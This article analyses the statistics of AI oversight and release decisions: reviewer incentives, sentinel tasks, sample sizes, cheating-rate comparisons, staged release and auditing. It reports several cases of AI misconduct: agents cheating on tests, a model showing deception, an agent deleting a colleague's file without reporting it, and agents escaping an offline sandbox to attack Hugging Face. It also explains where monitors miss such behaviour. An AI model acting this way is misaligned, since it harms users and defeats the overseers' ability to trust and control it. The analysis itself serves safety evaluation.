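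This reproduces the first two of three responses that the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative attributes to Bastani and Cachon's model. A rational employer may rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or limit or delay adoption. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier framework by the economist Susan Athey, in which the best-performing AI is not always the best choice for an organisation.

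More elaborate bonus schemes reduce the problem without removing it. An employer could make pay rise steeply near perfect accuracy and hardly at all below it. To keep up effort, the slope of the pay curve must still be at least proportional to $1/p$ at the accuracy the reviewer reaches. Adding up these slopes as accuracy improves gives a total that grows like $\ln(1/p)$. Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on accuracy can do better. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, the minimum payment triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, compared with a hundredfold increase under proportional pay. Both payments keep growing without limit as errors become rarer.

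The theorems depend on assumptions that an employer can sometimes avoid. One is that pay can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 0.1%, fining a reviewer \$800 for every escaped error would create the same incentive as the \$800 bonus, but the fines would average only 16 cents per output. Few employees would accept such a contract, although the threat of losing a licence or a job works in a similar way. The general proof also assumes that the same pay rule applies at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could instead reward whole batches with no mistakes and lengthen the batches as errors become rarer, but somebody would then have to verify every output in a very long batch.

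### Sentinel tasks

Employers can also avoid the problem by paying for corrections instead of correct outputs. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reward of \$800 for each confirmed correction gives the reviewer the same incentive and costs the employer an average of 64 cents per output. But the reviewer would earn the reward only once in about 1,250 outputs, and many people wouldn't work for such uncertain pay.

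Yin and colleagues make the rewards smaller and more frequent with sentinel tasks. In a share $\rho$ of tasks, the employer deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus $b$ if the reviewer corrects it. With the same effort cost as before, the reviewer's best choice is

$$e = \rho\, b.$$

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and each correction earns \$16, the reviewer catches 80% of errors for an average bonus of 64 cents per task, whether the AI errs in 10% of outputs or one in a million. The employer also pays for making the sentinels and for the time reviewers spend on them. Probe trials, which counter lapses of attention, work in much the same way, but sentinels would be useful even if reviewers never got bored.

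The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell sentinels from ordinary work, because their effort on a task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If reviewers in the example think an ordinary task has only a 1% chance of being a sentinel, they make 16% effort on it instead of 80%. If they can recognise every sentinel, they have no reason to check anything else.

Employers can make sentinels by altering correct AI answers or by reusing past AI mistakes. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues consider past mistakes harder to distinguish, since they are real AI errors. However, these include only the mistakes that someone caught. If the errors nobody caught are more plausible, reviewers may work hard, earn their bonuses and still miss them.

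The evidence for the scheme is also theoretical so far. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey, protein and income data, but with simulated reviewers whose behavior followed the model's assumptions. Even when those reviewers underestimated the chance of a sentinel by a fifth, the scheme gave more precise results than the alternatives for the same budget.

### Predictable strengths and weaknesses

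Bastani and Cachon recommend predictable strengths and weaknesses, and Lijo's model shows how much these can help oversight. Suppose two systems each err in 2% of drafts. One is equally reliable everywhere, while the other errs in 20% of drafts in a recognisable tenth of the work and never in the rest.

With the first system, the reviewer spends 4.3 minutes on every draft, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. With the second, the reviewer spends 15.8 minutes on each risky draft and none on the others, which averages 1.6 minutes per draft, about a third as much. Errors still get through in 0.85% of the risky drafts, but those are only a tenth of all drafts, so the overall rate falls to 0.085%.

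Predictability makes an even larger difference to pay. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct output, it has to offer \$40 on every draft for 80% of the first system's errors to be caught. The second system errs in 20% of risky drafts, so the employer has to offer only \$4 on each of those and nothing on the rest. This averages less than 40 cents per draft, about a hundredth as much. Concentrating the errors in a tenth of the drafts makes the bonus a tenth as large, and the employer has to offer it on only a tenth as many drafts.

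As with Models A and B, the uniform system would still do better if its error rate were low enough, here below 0.085%. The recommendation therefore applies only when the systems have broadly similar error rates and the errors stay where people expect them. If the second system also made errors in 0.5% of the supposedly safe drafts, which nobody checks, the overall escape rate would rise from 0.085% to more than 0.5%.

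People also need to recognise which work is risky. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to let AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its output. A radiologist with this skill would know which conditions the AI reads well and concentrate on the others.

One experiment gives some support to directing effort this way. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), 180 people identified objects in distorted images. They saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

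Many people in the second group exploited the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. They did this about 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the first group, and were slightly less accurate. On images that people tend to identify better than the AI, the third group's accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% in the first group.

Across all images the difference was only one percentage point, 65.3% against 64.3%. The third group also finished about 24 images in the five minutes allowed, compared with 25 in the first group, so it probably gave slightly fewer correct answers in total. The AI in this experiment was often wrong. If errors were rare, the approach would depend on whether the AI still had low confidence in its wrong outputs. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the most accurate agent's confidence on research tasks was barely better than guessing.

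## What a release decision can rest on when tests find few failures

A developer can hold a model back when tests reveal serious failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such a decision can rest on very few tests, since a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 runs.

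Approving the next model is harder because its tests may find almost nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models train without internet access and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These safeguards can limit the damage from failures the tests missed, but they don't make a clean test result stronger evidence of safety.

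### What a reader needs from a published result

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document published with the model. To interpret a low failure rate in a system card, a reader needs to know the number of independent tests, the share of failures the grader misses, and the smallest failure rate the test could have detected. As an example of the last, Williams and colleagues registered a threshold of 1 in 35,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4.

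OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has dozens of sections, including ones on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and threat models, so few readers will check those three numbers for every result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card section by section but tries to skip anything that looks as expected. That is sensible for a commentator, but it means that clean results get the least scrutiny, even though they depend most on sample size.

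Some government testers publish more of what a reader needs. UK AISI, a British government institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had already found, to estimate how much it missed, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If the monitor missed a fifth of the cheating, the true rate was about 17.6%. If none of the 475 runs had involved cheating, that result would have ruled out only rates above about 0.6%, even with a perfect monitor.

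The known examples may also make the monitor look better than it is, because people had noticed all of them. In its own review of test transcripts, NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed cases, as NIST acknowledges.

More capable models also need longer tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's updated tests include tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in its original tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer might want to test a model on 3,000 different tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. If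 each task takes a skilled person 20 hours, having people complete them all for comparison would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years.

Progress is even harder to measure when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In such work, a grader's mistakes may matter more than the number of tests.

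Outside evaluators can examine evidence that the public can't, but they may not be free to publish it. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a similar arrangement, in which METR and three other organisations will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with that much access could check sample sizes and grader accuracy directly, but everyone else would have to trust their summary.

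### Which differences in cheating rates are real

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

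*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant, or at least 125 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. The table assumes that every model's result is as precise as one from 140 independent runs and gives a 95% margin of error for each difference.

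| Models compared | Cheating rates | Difference, in percentage points | Do the runs support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8%, 1.1% | 0.3 ± 2.3 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8%, 4.1% | 3.3 ± 3.6 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1%, 8.0% | 3.9 ± 5.6 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8%, 8.0% | 7.2 ± 4.7 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1%, 14.1% | 10.0 ± 6.6 | Yes |
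| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0%, 18.6% | 10.6 ± 7.9 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9%, 62.8% | 11.9 ± 11.5 | Barely |

The large gaps are real, but the order among the best models could easily be due to chance. Gray Swan would need about 16,000 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.8% from 1.1%. The Grok result is also less certain than it looks. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all the models cheated equally often, nine or ten pairs would still differ by more than the margin of error by chance.

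The calculation treats every run as independent, but a model that cheats once in a scenario may well cheat in all five repeats. For predicting behaviour in new scenarios, the sample size is therefore closer to 25 than to 140. A model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. Missed cheating could also change the ranking. If graders caught only a fifth of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating but all of Opus 5.5's, the two models' true cheating rates would be about equal.

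Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions produce far larger samples. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Samples of that size can detect differences between models of a fraction of a percentage point, but a red team's success rate does not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### A release decision from start to finish

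A hypothetical assistant writes medication lists for patients leaving hospital. The hospitals expect to use it for 2 million lists a month and will tolerate at most 10 of those having a dangerously wrong dose.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Error rate allowed | 10 in 2 million, or 1 in 200,000 |
| Clean tests needed with a perfect grader | 600,000 |
| Clean tests needed if graders catch 80% of wrong doses | 750,000 |
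| Pharmacists' time at five minutes a test | 62,500 hours, or about 31 working years |
| Tests the developer can afford | 30,000 |
| Error rate that 30,000 clean tests can rule out | Above 1 in 8,000 |
| Wrong doses a month at that rate | 250 |

Even if all 30,000 tests pass, the upper limit on the assistant's failure rate is 25 times what the hospitals will accept. The actual rate may be much lower, but 30,000 tests are too few to show it.

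Paying for all 750,000 tests might not settle the matter either, because a good enough system could fail them. An assistant with half the tolerable error rate has only a 22% chance of finishing the tests without a recorded failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 2.7 million, more than 13 times better than the hospitals require. The developer could plan to allow a few failures, but would then need more tests.

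If the developer knows that all wrong doses occur in a recognisable tenth of lists, it can test only those, and the upper limit falls to 25 a month. If hospital pharmacists then check every list and catch 90% of the errors, at most 2.5 a month reach patients. That meets the target, but only if no errors occur outside that tenth and the hospital pharmacists catch the errors that got past the graders. The graders were pharmacists too, so the hospital pharmacists may well miss the same errors.

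No number of tests with these graders can set a limit on errors that the graders never notice. The detection rate of 80% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose the graders catch every misplaced decimal point but never notice a normal dose that is too high for a patient with kidney disease. The 30,000 clean tests then limit decimal errors to 1 in 10,000 but set no limit on kidney errors. Another 720,000 tests would tighten the limit on decimal errors and still set none on kidney errors. To learn anything about kidney errors, the developer needs a different check, such as a program that compares each dose with the patient's blood tests.

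### Releasing in stages

A developer can gather more evidence by releasing the assistant to a few hospitals first. If $n$ uses have produced no failure, the error rate is probably below $3/n$, so the next $k$ uses should produce at most about

$$\frac{3k}{n}$$

failures on average. A stage as large as all the earlier evidence combined may therefore bring three failures, and one ten times as large may bring 30.

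With graders who catch 80% of errors, the 30,000 tests are worth 24,000 perfectly graded ones. If the assistant is released everywhere for a month, $k$ is 2 million, which gives the same 250 wrong doses as before. To keep the expected number at one or less, the first stage can include only 8,000 lists. If these are clean too, $n$ rises to 32,000 and the next stage can be a third larger. Raising $n$ to 600,000 this way takes 12 stages. Doubling $n$ at each stage takes five, but each stage may produce three wrong doses.

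Staging limits the harm mainly because the developer can stop after the first reported failure. If people notice and report a share $s$ of the errors, an average of $1/s$ errors will have occurred by the first report, however common the errors are. If they report only one wrong dose in ten, the developer stops after an average of ten wrong doses instead of one, and a stage with no reported errors provides only a tenth as much evidence as it would if people reported every error.

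Each stage also has to last long enough for errors to be discovered. If a wrong dose takes a month to discover, the 12 stages take at least a year. The developer would probably want to update the model before then, which would weaken the evidence gathered so far.

The first users also have to resemble the later ones. A developer's own employees are convenient for an early stage, as in OpenAI's internal deployment, but they ask for different things than the public does.

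### Counting earlier grounds for confidence

The rule of three doesn't use anything the developer knew before testing. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability, lets developers use that knowledge without assuming more than they can defend. The developer states only one belief, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is at or below a very low value $\varepsilon$. The method then makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

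Suppose the developer wants to show that the error rate is no higher than $b$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$, and is initially sure to degree $\theta$ that it is at or below $\varepsilon$. The least favourable assumption is that a good system has an error rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, because a lower rate would make clean tests more likely. A bad system has a rate only just above $b$, because that makes it hardest for tests to expose. After $n$ clean tests, the developer's confidence that the rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

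$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For the medication assistant, $b$ is 1 in 200,000. Let $\varepsilon$ be ten times lower, 1 in 2 million. The table gives the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence with a perfect grader.

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 654,000 |
| 80% | 346,000 |
| 90% | 166,000 |
| 95% | none |

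One objection is that the answer depends heavily on the developer's confidence before testing, which somebody has to choose. A developer who starts out 95% sure can skip testing altogether, and developers have reasons to be optimistic. If the developer starts out 90% sure, the 30,000 tests it can run would raise its confidence only to 90.9%, so nearly all of its final confidence would come from its initial belief.

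Defenders of the method can reply that every release decision relies on some such belief, and that this method at least makes it visible. A regulator who is only 50% sure can use the first row and ask for 654,000 tests. The developer also has to account for any failures. If one of the 166,000 tests failed, the same two error rates would lower the developer's confidence from 90% to about 66%.

This makes a disagreement easier to see, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The initial belief has to come from elsewhere, such as the measured record of similar models or a reason a whole class of error can't occur. An earlier model's record is weaker support after retraining, and weaker still if nobody could have noticed that model's most plausible errors.

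### Auditing after release

By auditing real work, the developer avoids having to guess what users will ask for. If auditors are more likely to check some outputs than others, the developer can correct for this by weighting each error they find by one over the chance that they would check that output, as in importance sampling.

In Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, the auditing rule adjusts itself as errors turn up:

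1. Each output arrives with a confidence score, from the model itself or from a separate checker.
2. If the score is below a threshold, an auditor reviews the output and corrects any error before it takes effect. If it is above the threshold, the auditor reviews it only with a small probability $\gamma$.
3. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so that more outputs go to compulsory review.
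4. An error found in compulsory review lowers the threshold slightly.

The aim is to let only a chosen share $\alpha$ of the errors escape review. To do this with purely random checks, auditors would have to review a share $1-\alpha$ of everything, or 90% of outputs to catch 90% of errors. Gibbs and colleagues prove that their rule brings the share of escaping errors within

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors}}$$

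of the target, where $\eta$ controls how far the threshold moves at each step. The proof makes no assumption about the order in which errors arrive or the quality of the confidence scores. Poor scores only make the auditors do more work. (A developer choosing a score should compare how many errors each one finds at the planned budget. In one of Gulati and Wunder's tests, two scores were statistically indistinguishable on a standard measure of ranking quality, yet one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when auditors could review 5% of answers.)

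The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the number of errors, and rare errors accumulate slowly. Suppose the target is to let no more than 10% of errors escape, and auditors spot-check 1% of high-confidence outputs. One error found in a spot check stands for 100, of which 99 escaped. To meet the target, auditors would have to find another 890 errors in compulsory review. That many errors occur in about 3,000 outputs when 30% of outputs contain an error, as in one of the safety datasets that Gibbs and colleagues used, but in about 8.9 million when 1 in 10,000 does.

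Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all outputs instead. Its guarantee improves with every output, whether or not the output contains an error. But if errors are already rarer than the limit, the rule soon uses only spot checks, and the developer has to work out how much those can reveal.

For the medication assistant, 1% spot checks cover about 20,000 lists a month. If they find no wrong dose, that month's lists could still contain about 300. To rule out more than 10 in a single month, auditors would have to check about a quarter of all lists, or half a million. After 30 months of 1% checks without a wrong dose found, however, the upper limit would fall to about 10 a month, provided that neither the assistant nor its use had changed.

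The method also assumes that auditors are always right. In the kidney example, they would approve every wrong dose, so the estimate would still be zero after reweighting. Sentinel tasks can show how often auditors miss known kinds of error, but nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has recognised. When the doubt is about what users will do, audits are still better evidence than more tests of the old kind, because audits use real inputs.

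### Limiting what the system may do

If a developer can't show that failures are rare enough, it can make each failure less harmful. Suppose the hospitals stop using the assistant for drugs where a wrong dose can kill, and so decide they can tolerate 100 wrong doses a month instead of 10. They also use it for only a third of the remaining work, or about 667,000 lists a month. The allowed error rate then rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 6,700. To show that the assistant meets this rate, the developer needs about 25,000 tests in which the same graders find no errors, which it is able to run.

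Limiting an agent's actions can also reduce how much evidence the developer needs about its judgement. An agent that can move a colleague's file to a recoverable folder, but can't delete it, may make the same mistake just as often and do much less damage, because a person can undo the result. OpenAI already bases some restrictions on what a model could do rather than how often it fails. Its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for release.

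The best argument against limits is that hospital staff may make more dangerous errors than the assistant would. If staff write a dangerously wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 lists, they make 2,000 such errors a month across 2 million lists. The unrestricted assistant would make 250 if its error rate were at the upper limit supported by its 30,000 tests. Keeping it out of use because nobody has demonstrated a rate of 1 in 200,000 would therefore cause at least 1,750 extra errors a month.

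That argument is sound if the same graders measured both rates and the errors are equally harmful. It fails if the staff's errors are mostly misplaced decimal points that somebody notices at the next step, while the assistant's are kidney errors that nobody notices. A model can also make the same mistake in every hospital on the same day, which separate doctors are unlikely to do. The hospitals should therefore compare the harm under each arrangement, including harm from errors that graders might miss, before they reject a system for failing an absolute target.

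Limits on an agent can fail. If the agent must ask permission before every risky step, people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer who relies on a sandbox needs evidence that it holds even when a system is trying to escape.

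Limits are easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a database. An emergency stop is a poor substitute for limits on these actions, because an agent can do either in much less than 35 seconds.
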